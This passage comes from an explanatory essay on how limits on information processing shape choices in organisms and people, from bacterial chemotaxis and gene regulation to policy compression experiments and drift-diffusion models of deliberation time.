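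A soft rule with a fixed trade-off between loss and information gives the robot as much reason to choose carefully in rare situations as in common ones, even though rare situations add little to its average loss. If a fire occurs once in 1,000 runs, averaging divides both the loss from it and the information used to respond to it by 1,000, so the trade-off between them doesn't change. However, a robot that almost never needs the fire extinguisher learns a default that gives using it a tiny probability, so choosing it takes many bits.

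### Coarse goals and near ones

Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat all routes there as the same. If they also want a coffee on the way, they have to separate the routes that pass the café from those that don't. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) use this observation to build a theory of how agents represent the world. In their theory, an agent groups courses of action that serve its goal equally well and ignores the differences within each group. They call these groups *telic states*, from the Greek word for a purpose or end.

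Two policies will hardly ever have exactly the same chance of success, so Amir and colleagues put them in the same group if their chances differ by at most ε. A larger ε gives a coarser goal, with fewer distinctions for the agent to track.

But a coarse goal can also require more capacity, because the next group may be far from what the agent does now. Amir and colleagues measure that distance by the relative entropy between the new policy and the old one, and limit how far the agent can move in one change. Suppose an agent moves along a line in random steps with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its goal requires an average of 2. Changing its policy directly takes 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. If it first aims for an average of 1, makes that its new default and then aims for 2, each change takes only 0.5 nats, or about 0.7 bits. An agent with a capacity of 1 bit per change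 can therefore reach the goal only in stages.

*Learning telic-controllable state representations*, an earlier paper by the same group (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024), turns this into an algorithm. When a goal is too far from the agent's default policy, the algorithm inserts a reachable intermediate goal, and the agent continues from there. Finer goals are generally easier to reach in this sense, because a smaller improvement counts as progress.

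The paper's example is less convincing than the idea. A simulated animal in a corridor has a capacity of 1 bit per step. By the paper's formulas, the animal can still meet its goal when the center of the feeding area shifts from 2 to 2.5, using a policy that departs from the default by less than half a bit per step, yet the paper treats the food as out of reach there. Neither paper tests the theory with a new experiment on people or animals.

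The 2025 paper's example from chess is easier to accept. Checkmate is a poor goal for the opening because a player who can plan only a few moves ahead can't tell which moves bring it closer. Developing the pieces and controlling the center are goals the player can pursue within those few moves.

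## How tight are the information limits on living things?

The colony and pond models penalize the use of information, but they don't show that real organisms face such a penalty. Tkačik and Bialek (2014) point out in *Information processing in living systems* that any goal requires some minimum number of bits, but this minimum matters little if bits are easy to get. If they are hard to get, selection for better performance also favors mechanisms that get more bits from the same resources.

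### What a bit costs a nerve cell

Cells get the energy for most of their work from a molecule called ATP. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, compared light-sensing cells in the eyes of four fly species. They measured each cell's information rate by recording its voltage under a randomly flickering light, repeating the flicker to separate signal from noise. They estimated its energy use from its voltage and electrical resistance, using a model of the pumps that keep the cell charged.

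In bright light, a cell from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* carried about 200 bits per second, and one from the larger flesh fly carried about 1,100. Dividing energy use by these rates gives roughly 3 million ATP molecules per bit for the fruit fly and 10 million for the flesh fly. *Cytoskeletal Signaling* gives a similar range, 1 to 10 million, for nerve signals of this kind. Sending a bit across a chemical synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, takes only about 10,000 ATP molecules.

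The energy used per bit therefore isn't constant, whereas the theory uses a fixed value, 1/β. It also varies within a single cell. About a fifth of a cell's maximum energy use goes on keeping it ready in the dark. This amount is fixed, so the energy per bit falls as the light brightens and the cell transmits more bits. It falls about threefold in the fruit fly and tenfold in the largest cells. Niven and colleagues conclude that selection should act strongly against capacity an animal doesn't need. That seems right, but it is an argument for smaller cells, not for saving bits in each decision, because the energy has already been spent on the signal even if the animal ignores it.

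### How much information reaches behavior

Very little of what the human senses take in affects what people do. In a survey of human tasks, Zheng and Meister put total sensory input at about a billion bits per second and behavioral output at about 10. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites both figures but notes that the second is contested. Speech is faster, at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. (People speak some languages faster than others, but the faster ones pack fewer bits into each syllable.)

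*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses typing to explain what the 10-bit figure measures. The rate depends on typing speed and the entropy of the text. English is so predictable that it carries only about 1 bit per character, so someone who types 10 characters per second produces about 10 bits per second. Hitting the keys harder doesn't raise the rate, because the text stays the same.

These rates measure how fast people express information, not how much they can use in a decision. Typing speed depends on fingers as well as thought. Even at 10 bits per second, the quiz contestant would need only a tenth of a second to take in the one bit that identifies the better door. Such a limit would matter to someone making many decisions in the same second, but hardly at all for a single choice between two doors.

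### A few bits per gene

Single cells have much less information to work with. *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that a mammalian cell transmits only enough information to choose between two responses. Gene regulation can convey a little more. A gene's expression level (how much of its protein the cell makes) can reflect conditions outside the cell, but it has a limited range and fluctuates even when those conditions stay the same. *Information and fitness* (Taylor, Tishby and Bialek, 2007) estimates that the most it can convey is less than 3 bits, and typically less than 2. Tkačik and Bialek report that the expression levels of some pairs of genes share more than 1 bit, so genes aren't simply on or off.

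Taylor and colleagues asked how many bits of information a bacterium needs about its environment. In their model, the environment is the state, the expression level is the action, and the growth rate is the utility. For each average growth rate, the utility-information curve gives the minimum number of bits the expression level must carry about the environment. A cell needs more bits to keep up with faster-growing competitors, so selection for growth also raises the amount of information that cells need.

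Taylor and colleagues use the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which needs certain proteins to digest the sugar lactose. Making these proteins slows growth, so the best amount depends on how much lactose there is. From published growth measurements, they calculated that adjusting the amount perfectly would give an average growth advantage of 1.6% over the range of conditions they assumed. A cell can get about 1% with protein levels that carry almost no information about lactose, but getting the last 0.1% requires well over 1 bit.

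A growth advantage of a tenth of a percent is enough for cells with finer control to outcompete cells with a simple on-off switch over thousands of generations. In this example, even unlimited lactose sped up growth by only about 10%. Taylor and colleagues expect the differences to be nearly ten times as large for a nutrient that truly limits growth.

Close to the maximum, the information needed is approximately

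$$I_{\min}\approx I_0+\frac{D}{2}\log_2\frac{D\,f_{\max}}{2\,(f_{\max}-f)}$$

where f is the average growth rate, f_max is the highest possible average, D is the number of genes the cell has to control and I₀ is a constant. Each halving of the shortfall takes another half a bit per gene. The reason is that growth falls off with the square of the error near a smooth peak, so the cell has to reduce its errors only by a factor of √2.

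Taylor and colleagues conjecture that the minimum information needed for reasonable growth is close to the maximum that gene regulation can carry, though they say there is too little data for a firm conclusion. The lactose example supports this only if "reasonable" means nearly perfect. More than half of the advantage requires almost no information, so a capacity of 2 bits mainly restricts the last tenth of a percent.

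### Forty bits for fast growth

A whole metabolism has many more settings than a single gene. De Martino, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical mechanics for metabolic networks during steady-state growth*, modeled 86 reactions in *E. coli*'s core metabolism. The rates of these reactions, called fluxes, can vary in only 23 independent ways, because the cell must use up each compound as fast as it makes it. The standard method assumes that the cell uses the combination of fluxes that gives the fastest growth. De Martino and colleagues instead used a soft rule with a uniform default over all feasible combinations.

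At the value of β that best fits the measured fluxes, cells grow at 60–80% of the maximum rate. This fit matches the measurements better than strict maximization does, both for normal cells and for several mutants. Strict maximization also wrongly predicts that cells don't use one particular pathway.

In the model, growing at about 80% of the maximum rate takes at least 40 bits, and the requirement increases without limit as growth approaches the maximum. Above about 90%, halving the remaining shortfall also halves the variation in every flux, which takes 1 more bit for each of the 23 independent directions, or 23 bits. The requirement per direction is twice Taylor and colleagues' figure per gene because growth here peaks at a sharp corner, where the loss is proportional to the error rather than to its square.

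The 40 bits are the relative entropy from a default in which the cell has no control over its fluxes, not a measure of what the cell learns about its surroundings. The growth medium in the model never changes, so there is only one state and the policy complexity is zero. Evolution may also have fixed some of the settings in the cell's enzymes, in which case each cell doesn't have to specify them again. The 40 bits average about 1.7 bits for each of the 23 directions, which is within the usual capacity of a gene.

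De Martino and colleagues also tried a simple model in which regulation itself slows growth, since more precise control takes more molecules. With about 23 regulatory channels, each additional 11.5 bits roughly doubles this slowdown once control is fairly precise. Net growth is then fastest at an intermediate β, which could explain why cells don't reach the maximum. But the model doesn't determine the size of the slowdown, so it can't establish that this is the reason. The soft rule's good fit can't establish it either, because the rule is also the most random distribution with a given average, as the dice example showed.

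### Bacteria that swim toward food

*E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. If the concentration of an attractant such as an amino acid is rising, the cell tends to swim longer before it tumbles, so it drifts toward the source. Knowing before every tumble whether the concentration is rising or falling would take about 1 bit per second.

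Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information the cells really use. In hundreds of immobilized cells, they recorded how strongly an internal signaling enzyme responded to small changes in concentration and how much it fluctuated without any change. Combining this with the tracks of swimming cells gave the rate at which the enzyme picks up information about whether the concentration is rising. They also measured how fast cells drift toward the attractant, and worked out the fastest drift that any swimmer of this kind could achieve with the same information. Their fitted results give the following figures:

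| Distance over which concentration rises 2.7-fold | Bits per second | Drift, as a share of swimming speed | Fastest possible drift with that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.002 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 5 mm | 0.009 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 2.5 mm | 0.035 | 7.6% | 11.5% |

The cells use only a small fraction of a bit per second, yet they reach about 66% of the maximum speed that this much information allows. Doubling the drift takes four times as much information, just as doubling a small gap did in the two-door example.

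A lack of available information does not seem to explain such low rates. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) found that in shallow gradients, cells encode about 100 times less information than the arriving molecules of attractant provide, mainly because of noise in their own signaling. The molecules arrive at random, which limits how accurately any sensor could measure their concentration, and biologists had long thought that bacteria came close to this limit.

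The cell's machinery may be unable to get closer to the physical limit, or selection may have shaped it for other tasks as well, such as staying where the concentration is highest. Getting more information may also take more resources than it is worth, and the theory of information prices depends on this explanation. Mattingly and colleagues suggest measuring individual cells and mutants. If some come closer to the limit, the machinery can't be the obstacle, but the other two explanations would remain possible.

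Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, argues that losing so much information may do little harm. Noise makes some swims too long and others too short, but in shallow gradients these errors cancel out, so the average drift stays the same. However, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) describes simulations in which an ideal cell that used all the available information drifted a few times faster than a real one. Both claims can be true, because noise needn't slow down a cell that responds to the gradient with a given strength, but a cell with less noise could respond more strongly. If faster drift helps a cell to grow, some drawback or constraint must explain why cells don't achieve such a large increase.

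### Parsimony, noise or hedging

In *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, Polani (2011) proposes a *principle of information parsimony*, which holds that organisms minimize the information they need to achieve sufficient utility. They would then accept slightly worse results when this saves a lot of information, as the soft policy in the colony model does. Tishby and Polani expect selection to favor sensors that pick up only the information that affects an organism's rewards. Parsimony is compatible with the argument of Taylor and colleagues, because competition raises the performance an organism needs, and parsimony means reaching that performance with as few bits as possible.

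Under parsimony, information is a resource like energy, but unlike energy, it isn't additive, as Polani (2020) warns in *Information and decision-making*. For example, the depot's label and coin toss were informative only together. So adding up the bits that an organism's parts carry doesn't give the organism's total.

Measurements support the claims that information capacity takes energy and that cells have few bits to work with, although some of the figures also depend on models. The claim that natural selection produced soft or tolerance-based rules in response to these limits is an inference, and variable behavior has other possible explanations.

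An organism's errors may simply come from noise. Chemical reactions that involve few molecules fluctuate, and a cell may have no way to prevent this. Noise unrelated to utility should make serious errors about as common as minor ones, whereas a soft rule makes serious errors rarer. A merely noisy organism should therefore fall well below the utility-information curve. Taylor and colleagues propose measuring growth and gene expression in the same individuals to find out where real cells lie. The 66% figure for swimming *E. coli* is the closest to such a test so far. It suggests that the cells make good use of the information they have, but not that they limit their information to save resources.

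Variation can also hedge against uncertain conditions. Suppose each generation is equally likely to be wet or dry, and a cell leaves four offspring if its type suits the weather and none if it doesn't. A population of a single type dies out in the first bad generation. A population that always produces half of each type doubles every generation without any information about the weather. If its cells could predict the weather perfectly, it would quadruple, so 1 bit of information adds one doubling per generation. John Kelly proved a general version of this for gamblers in 1956, showing that information limits how fast their winnings can grow.

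Hedging and soft rules can look alike. In the lactose model, expression levels vary widely between cells when they carry almost no information, and Taylor and colleagues interpret this as diversity that helps a population survive in a range of conditions. Variation may have other benefits. The metabolic model of De Martino and colleagues predicts that cells adapt more slowly to change as their average growth approaches the maximum. Endres notes that noise can produce occasional very long swims, which help bacteria explore when food is patchy.

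All of these benefits depend on conditions varying. If a population lives for many generations in a constant, uniform environment, selection should gradually remove variation that served only as a hedge. Variation should remain if it comes from unavoidable noise or if precise control takes too many resources.

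## Do people and animals simplify their choices as the theory predicts?

In a laboratory task, the experimenter sets how much each action is worth and how often each situation occurs, and so can calculate the utility-information curve and see how close a person or a mouse comes to it. Nobody knows either quantity exactly for a bacterium. Most of these laboratory tasks resemble the parcel depot, with pictures instead of labels and keys instead of vans. A picture appears, the person presses a key, and the screen shows whether that key earned a reward. Psychologists call the theory *policy compression* when they apply it this way.

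### Which mistakes the theory predicts

Almost any theory of choice allows for some wrong key presses. The soft rule with a learned default also predicts which wrong keys people will press. Suppose three pictures appear equally often. The left key earns a point for two of them, the middle key earns a point for the third, and the right key never earns anything. When the third picture appears, plain softmax and the soft rule with a learned default choose as follows:

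| Rule | Price, in points per nat | Middle key (correct) | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.5 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Learned default | 0.5 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Plain softmax | 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Learned default | 1 | 31% | 69% | 0% |

An agent using plain softmax makes its mistakes equally often on the two wrong keys. With a learned default, it makes every mistake on the left key, which it presses most often overall. This bias toward the left key grows as information becomes harder to process, so it should be stronger when people have more pictures to remember or less time to respond. If taking in information takes time, people with more complex policies should also respond more slowly.

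### Three pictures and three keys

*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) tested these predictions on 200 online workers. Everyone did three tasks, each with a control and a test condition, and the order was random. Every condition had three pictures and three keys, and people normally had two seconds to respond. Each effect size in the table is the average within-person difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

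| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control condition | All pictures equally common | Each picture has its own key | 2 seconds to respond |
| Test condition | One picture three times as common as each of the others | One key works for every picture, and two pictures also have a second key that works | 1 second to respond |
| Policy complexity | No clear change | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Reward | +0.34 | +0.89 | −0.49 |
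| Response time | −0.36 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Lean toward the frequent key | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.31 and 0.34 | 0.32 |

In the first task, the two wrong keys for each of the rarer pictures gave equally low rewards, but people still slightly preferred the key that was correct for the common picture. They also earned more than in the control condition without an increase in policy complexity, as the theory predicts. But they saw the common picture 90 times instead of 30, so extra practice could explain some of that gain.

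In the second task, people were far from the theory's optimum. One key always earned the reward, whatever the picture. Pressing it every time would earn every reward and use no information, so it is the best policy if using information carries any penalty at all. People leaned toward this key, but their policy complexity fell only a little. Their behavior is closer to a version of the model in which the agent gradually learns its policy and default.

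The third task gives the most convincing result. Two of the pictures shared a key, and halving the response time made people press that key more often for the third picture, where it was wrong. They didn't press the second-best key more often for the other two pictures. If time pressure had only added random mistakes, both kinds of mistake would probably have become more common.

The evidence that the lean grows with the number of pictures is weaker. Lai and Gershman reanalyzed an older experiment in which 40 people learned sets of different sizes. The lean appeared at every set size, but it grew only slightly as the sets got larger, and perhaps not steadily.

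They also fitted eight models to each person's choices and response times. The five with policy compression fitted better than two versions of a standard reward-learning model and a model that combines reward learning with a limited working memory. This result is not decisive, because the three rival models also used a different formula for response times, and some of the difference in fit may come from that. None of the three included a simple tendency to repeat the same key. The standard model is also a weak baseline. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found in a large dataset that successful models of human reward learning need a much richer memory of the past than a running estimate of each action's reward.

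People who had a complex policy in one task tended to have complex policies in the others, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. Lai and Gershman note that this could reflect a stable limit on how much each person can process, or only how much effort each person chose to make.

### Response time and Hick's law

In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that each doubling of the number of options adds roughly the same delay to people's choices. We'd expect this if the brain found the right response by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each taking the same time, because doubling the options adds one question. In policy compression, response time depends on policy complexity instead of the number of options, so it can change even when the number of options stays the same.

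In all three of Lai and Gershman's tasks, people with more complex policies responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. The rival models predicted the opposite. But people who barely look at the pictures will respond quickly, and their key presses will depend little on the pictures, so differences in effort alone could produce this correlation. Policy complexity can't be the whole explanation either, since people got faster in the first task with no clear change in complexity. The model therefore has a second term, which adds time when the policy for a picture is still undecided. (That term also matters for choices between nearly equal options, which often take people longest.)

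A better test varies how much time is worth. Suppose a careful response takes 0.9 seconds and earns 0.7 points on average, while a hasty one takes 0.4 seconds and earns 0.5. With no pause between trials, hasty responses earn 1.25 points per second and careful ones only 0.78. With a two-second pause after each response, careful responses earn more, at 0.24 points per second against 0.21.

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, varied this pause for 198 people. With longer pauses, people used more complex policies and responded more slowly. They were also less likely to wrongly press a key that was correct for two of the four pictures. Most theories of speed and accuracy would predict slower, more accurate responses, but not this weaker bias toward one key. In a second experiment, 99 people had six keys and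 two, four or six pictures. Policy complexity and response time both rose with the number of pictures. A standard model in which evidence for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold could reproduce the rise in complexity but not the rise in response time.

If people had a fixed capacity that they always used in full, the length of the pause shouldn't matter. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) compared penalty formulas across four experiments that varied the pause, the number of pictures and the size of the rewards. People adjusted their policy complexity, and a penalty that grows with the square of policy complexity fit best. Under that formula, the second bit adds three times as much penalty as the first, so the penalty per bit isn't constant. The predicted lean remains, because the best way to use any given number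 of bits is still a soft rule with a learned default. Liu and colleagues planned their tests of behavior in advance, but not this comparison of formulas. The comparison also assumes that bits are the right unit, which economists have tested separately in experiments on attention.

### Using only some of the keys

Three keys are easy to remember, but most real situations offer far more actions. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) gave people six pictures and seven keys. For each picture, one of the six number keys earned 1 point and the other five lost 0.18. The seventh key was safe and earned 0.2 points for any picture. People had half a second, one second or two seconds to respond, and lost 1 point if they missed the deadline. The experimenters showed them the correct keys beforehand, so they had little to discover by trial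 and error.

With shorter deadlines, people used simpler policies, earned less and used fewer different keys. They also pressed the safe key more often, which fits the theory, because someone who ignores the pictures earns 0.2 points per trial with the safe key and only about 0.02 with any other key.

Saving bits doesn't explain why people would leave keys out. Someone who presses the correct key for four pictures and the safe key for the other two earns 0.73 points per trial and uses 2.25 bits. A policy that used all six number keys and made mistakes on 4% of trials would also use 2.25 bits but earn 0.95 points. Using fewer keys therefore makes sense only if keeping each possible action in mind takes effort that the bits don't measure. For this reason, Liu and Gershman treat the number of actions a person considers as a second limit, separate from policy complexity.

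If people consider only a few actions, their choice depends on which ones come to mind. Earlier studies found that people tend to think of options that are good in general, even when these are bad in the case at hand. Liu and Gershman simulated a task with 16 states and 32 actions to see when this helps. When the agent considered few actions and used a simple policy, drawing actions in proportion to their average value worked better than drawing them with equal probability. The advantage shrank as the policy became more complex, because the best action in a particular state is often not one of the best on average.

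The experiment counted the keys people pressed, which may differ from the keys they considered. A person can think of a key and reject it, or hit one by accident. People who used more keys had more complex policies (a correlation of 0.67), but this is partly due to how complexity is calculated, since a policy that uses only two keys can't have a complexity above one bit. The sample may also understate the effect of time pressure, because Liu and Gershman excluded 26 of the 101 people they recruited for missing 20 or more deadlines.

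Of the 75 people who remained, 13 scored well below what they would have scored by pressing the safe key every time. They used six or seven keys, but their choices depended little on the pictures. No limit on bits or on the number of actions explains this. Liu and Gershman suspect that these people had a poor idea of how much reward each key gave. The main results hold when these people are excluded.

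### Mice and dopamine

Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, reanalyzed 55 sessions in which five mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. The pattern was sometimes faint, and correct answers on one side earned twice as much water as those on the other. The mice typically came within about 3% of the highest reward possible for their policy complexity. When unsure, they leaned toward the side they chose more often in that session.

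The theory alone doesn't explain why mice make more mistakes with faint patterns. A correct turn earned the same amount of water whether the pattern was faint or clear, so an agent that knew which pattern it was seeing would have no reason to treat the two differently. Gershman and Lak accounted for the mouse's uncertainty about what it saw by blending the values of neighboring contrasts. The model's accuracy rises gradually with contrast because of this assumption about eyesight, not because of a limit on the policy.

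The new part of the study concerns dopamine. Dopamine cells in the midbrain respond strongly when a reward is better than expected, and many researchers think that animals learn from this signal. In some models of policy compression, the signal is also smaller when the action has a high *policy cost*, log[π(a|s)/p(a)], so the animal learns less from rewards that take a lot of information to get. Suppose a mouse turns right half the time overall. If it turns right 95% of the time when it sees a clear pattern on the right, that turn has a policy cost of 0.93 bits. If it turns right only 60% of the time when the pattern is faint, the policy cost is 0.26 bits.

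As predicted, Gershman and Lak found that the recorded dopamine responses were weaker when policy cost was higher, after controlling for the amount of water and the average reward for each choice. But policy cost is also high when the mouse can see the pattern clearly and is probably confident. Lak and colleagues, who first published the recordings in 2020, had linked the dopamine signals to confidence. The reanalysis controls only for a linear effect of expected reward, so part of the effect of confidence could be mistaken for an effect of policy cost. An experiment could separate the two effects by making one side correct more often, which changes how often the mouse turns each way without making the patterns clearer.

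### Repeated movements

People who reach in one direction many times drift toward that direction when they reach elsewhere. Deng and Haith (2024), in *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck*, derive this from the same soft rule. If the loss from a bad start grows with the square of the error, and past movements cluster around a direction s₀ in a bell curve, then a reach toward a target at s goes on average in the direction

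$$\frac{\beta s+\kappa s_0}{\beta+\kappa},$$

where κ measures how tightly the past movements cluster. The drift is proportional to the distance between the target and the usual direction, which earlier experiments had already found. It should also be larger when β is low.

Deng and Haith argue that the non-dominant hand has less capacity because its movements are more variable. They had 28 people reach for seven targets with each hand. At first the targets appeared equally often, and then the middle one appeared on 70% of trials. For the outermost targets, 60° from the middle one, the results correspond to a drift of about 4.3° for the non-dominant hand and 2.3° for the dominant one. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the experiment didn't measure either hand's capacity independently.

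They also reanalyzed an experiment in which 16 people made slow and fast reaches. A fast reach leaves less time to correct a bad start, and in a model of arm control, the same starting error causes 6.7 times as much loss in a fast reach as in a slow one. If the drift is 3° for a slow reach to a target 30° away, the formula predicts about 0.5° for a fast one. In the data, only the slow reaches drifted.

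This result supports a fixed penalty per unit of information rather than the fixed capacity that Deng and Haith use to introduce their theory. Under a fixed capacity, multiplying every loss by 6.7 would leave the best policy unchanged, so the drift should be the same at both speeds. The result doesn't contradict the finding that time pressure makes people favor frequent keys more. In the reaching experiment, people saw the target for at least 0.45 seconds before the signal to move, so speed limited their corrections but not their preparation.

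An older explanation is that people are unsure where the target is and assume it is near its usual place. Standard statistics then gives an equation of the same form. The simple version of this explanation doesn't predict an effect of speed. That favors Deng and Haith's explanation, but the evidence comes from only 16 people.

### Would a habit look the same?

An agent can make the predicted mistakes and come very close to the optimal curve without optimizing anything. Suppose it knows every correct key in the three-picture example, but on 30% of trials it repeats its previous key press without looking at the picture. When the third picture appears, it presses the left key 20% of the time and never presses the right key, so its mistakes favor the left key, as the theory predicts. It earns 0.867 points per trial using 0.37 bits, and no policy using that much information could earn more than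 0.872.

Forgetting can have the same result, depending on how the agent guesses. If it forgets the correct key on 30% of trials and then guesses in proportion to how often each key is correct, its choices have the same probabilities as those of the agent that repeats itself. If it guesses evenly among the three keys, its mistakes don't lean either way, and it earns 0.80 points when it could earn 0.885. So the lean is evidence against guessing evenly, but it can't distinguish an optimal trade-off from a habit. Nor can the finding that some mice came within 3% of the curve.

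*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (Collins, 2025) gives evidence for a slightly different kind of habit. Collins analyzed seven datasets with 594 people, who learned which of three keys went with each of two to six pictures. Anyone who learns from rewards should become less likely to repeat a key that has already failed for a picture. People avoided their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures, but mostly didn't when there were six. In two datasets, their mistakes late in learning with six pictures tended to repeat earlier ones.

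Collins's best-fitting model combines a working memory that learns and forgets quickly with a habit process that makes people more likely to repeat whatever key they pressed for a picture, right or wrong. The habit process alone would learn nothing useful, but working memory leads people to press the correct keys often enough that those presses become habits too. Models with policy compression could not reproduce the pattern of repeated mistakes. Collins notes that some learning from rewards may still occur alongside the two processes.

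This habit is specific to each picture, so it doesn't by itself explain why people favor keys that are frequent across pictures. A general tendency to repeat key presses could explain it. Every model Collins tested included that tendency, but the rival models in Lai and Gershman's comparison did not. A fair test would fit a model with both the picture-specific habit and the general tendency to Lai and Gershman's three tasks.

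The best evidence that people weigh rewards against information is that they adjust when circumstances change. A blind habit should not weaken just because the next trial will start two seconds later, yet people relied less on the shared key when the pause was longer. However, an urge to repeat the last key may simply fade during a pause. A response to changed rewards would be harder to explain by habit. If the experimenter announced that one picture was now worth ten times as much, someone weighing rewards against information should immediately make fewer mistakes on that picture, while someone acting from habit would carry on as before.

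Habit and optimization are partly compatible explanations. A brain that repeats its common actions when it is short of time or memory gets most of the benefit of the optimal policy without calculating it, which may be why natural selection or experience favored the habit. In that case, the theory would explain why the habit is useful but not how people choose. It would also predict less well where the habit works badly, as in the task where one key was always right and people still used the others.

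## Do people stop deliberating when the options are nearly equal?

The physicist Edward Fredkin noticed that the more equally attractive two options are, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters. This is known as Fredkin's paradox, and it implies that an agent that thinks until it is sure will spend the most time on its least important decisions.

Even in quick choices between gambles, people take longer when the options are nearly equal. In an experiment in *Neural Dynamics of Processing Probability Weight and Monetary Magnitude in the Evaluation of a Risky Reward*, people chose between a 20% chance of 50 yuan and a 66% chance of 15 yuan. These gambles are worth 10 and 9.9 yuan on average, and people took 776 milliseconds to decide. When the second gamble offered 40 yuan instead of 15, raising its average value to 26.4 yuan, everyone chose it, and they took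 551 milliseconds. People therefore spent about 40% longer on the choice where a mistake would lose them 0.1 yuan on average than on the one where it would lose them more than 16.

### Why near ties take longest

Psychologists often explain such response times with the *drift-diffusion model*. The agent receives a stream of noisy evidence about which option is better and keeps a running total, which rises when the evidence favors one option and falls when it favors the other. On average, the total moves toward the better option by the gap Δ every second, but noise pushes it around with a standard deviation of 1 over one second. The agent chooses when the total reaches a threshold z in either direction. With a fixed threshold,

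$$\text{average time}=\frac{z}{\Delta}\tanh(\Delta z),\qquad \Pr(\text{error})=\frac{1}{1+e^{2\Delta z}}$$

For a threshold of 2, this gives:

| Gap | Average time | Chance of error | Average gain over a coin flip | Gain per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 s | 0.03% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.9 s | 1.8% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 s | 12% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 s | 40% | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
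| 0 | 4.0 s | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Near ties take longest because the evidence barely favors either option, so the agent has to wait for noise to carry the total to a threshold. The wait is still finite, unlike that of the agent who needed the same certainty for every gap, because a fixed threshold lets accuracy fall as the gap shrinks. But the agent spends four times as long on a tie as on a gap of 2, and gains nothing from it. The gain per second is Δ²/2z, so it is a hundred times smaller when the gap is ten times smaller.

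### Thresholds that fall with time

An agent can avoid much of this waste by demanding less evidence the longer it has been thinking. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) shows when this is optimal. If every second carries the same penalty and the agent knows the size of the gap between the options, but not which is better, a fixed threshold is best. If the agent doesn't know the gap, the time it has spent helps it estimate the gap. An evidence total of 1 after one second suggests a gap of about 1, but the same total after ten seconds suggests a gap of about 0.1, which is hardly worth more thought. The best threshold therefore falls toward zero, and in the long run it halves each time the elapsed time doubles.

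A falling threshold works like a tolerance, because an agent that has looked for long enough without finding a clear difference accepts either option. A plain deadline is the simplest version. Suppose the agent always stops after T seconds and takes whichever option is ahead. It will often be wrong when the gap is small, but those errors lose little, and it will rarely be wrong when the gap is large. Its average loss is therefore at most about

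$$\frac{0.17}{\sqrt{T}}$$

whatever the gap. The limit is 0.17 units for a one-second deadline and half that for four seconds. As with a soft rule, this limits the average and not each choice. After one second, the agent still picks the wrong option 2.3% of the time when the gap is 2.

Falling thresholds also make slow choices less accurate than fast ones, even for the same pair of options, because late choices require less evidence. Under a fixed threshold, speed and accuracy are unrelated for a given pair. Fudenberg and colleagues show that people in an earlier choice experiment chose faster, on average, when they picked the option they ranked higher, which fits a falling threshold better than a fixed one. But we can't tell from this whether people's thresholds fall fast enough.

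### Too long on small stakes

Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, reported that people consistently spend time inefficiently on choices where they are close to indifferent. Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, tested this in two studies where people made many choices under time pressure. People spent longer on problems where the options were close in value, even when they had incentives not to. They would have done best to save their time for problems where the best option was worth much more than the alternative. When the experimenters cut off decisions that took too long, people used their time better and earned more.

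People may also mistake difficulty for importance. Scientific American's *Lingering with a Decision Breeds More Indecision* describes an experiment in which volunteers chose between two flights. Some were told that the trip was long and the choice important, and others that the trip was easy and either flight would do. The options were printed in either a readable size or a tiny one. Type size made no difference to how long people took over the important choice, but people making the unimportant choice took much longer with the tiny type, longer even than those making the important one. Slower reading alone can't explain this result, because the tiny type slowed only the people with little at stake.

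### When taking longer is rational

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, dispute the conclusion that spending longer on close choices is irrational. A smaller gap in value between the options makes the choice less important, which is a reason to spend less time on it. It also makes the better option harder to identify, so an extra second of thought may improve the choice more than it would in an easy case, where the agent is already nearly certain. How long the agent should deliberate depends on which effect is larger.

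The drift-diffusion model makes it possible to calculate the best time. Suppose each second costs c and picking the better option instead of the worse one gains G. If the agent knows the gap but not which option is better, the best threshold satisfies

$$2\Delta z+\sinh(2\Delta z)=\frac{G\,\Delta^2}{c}$$

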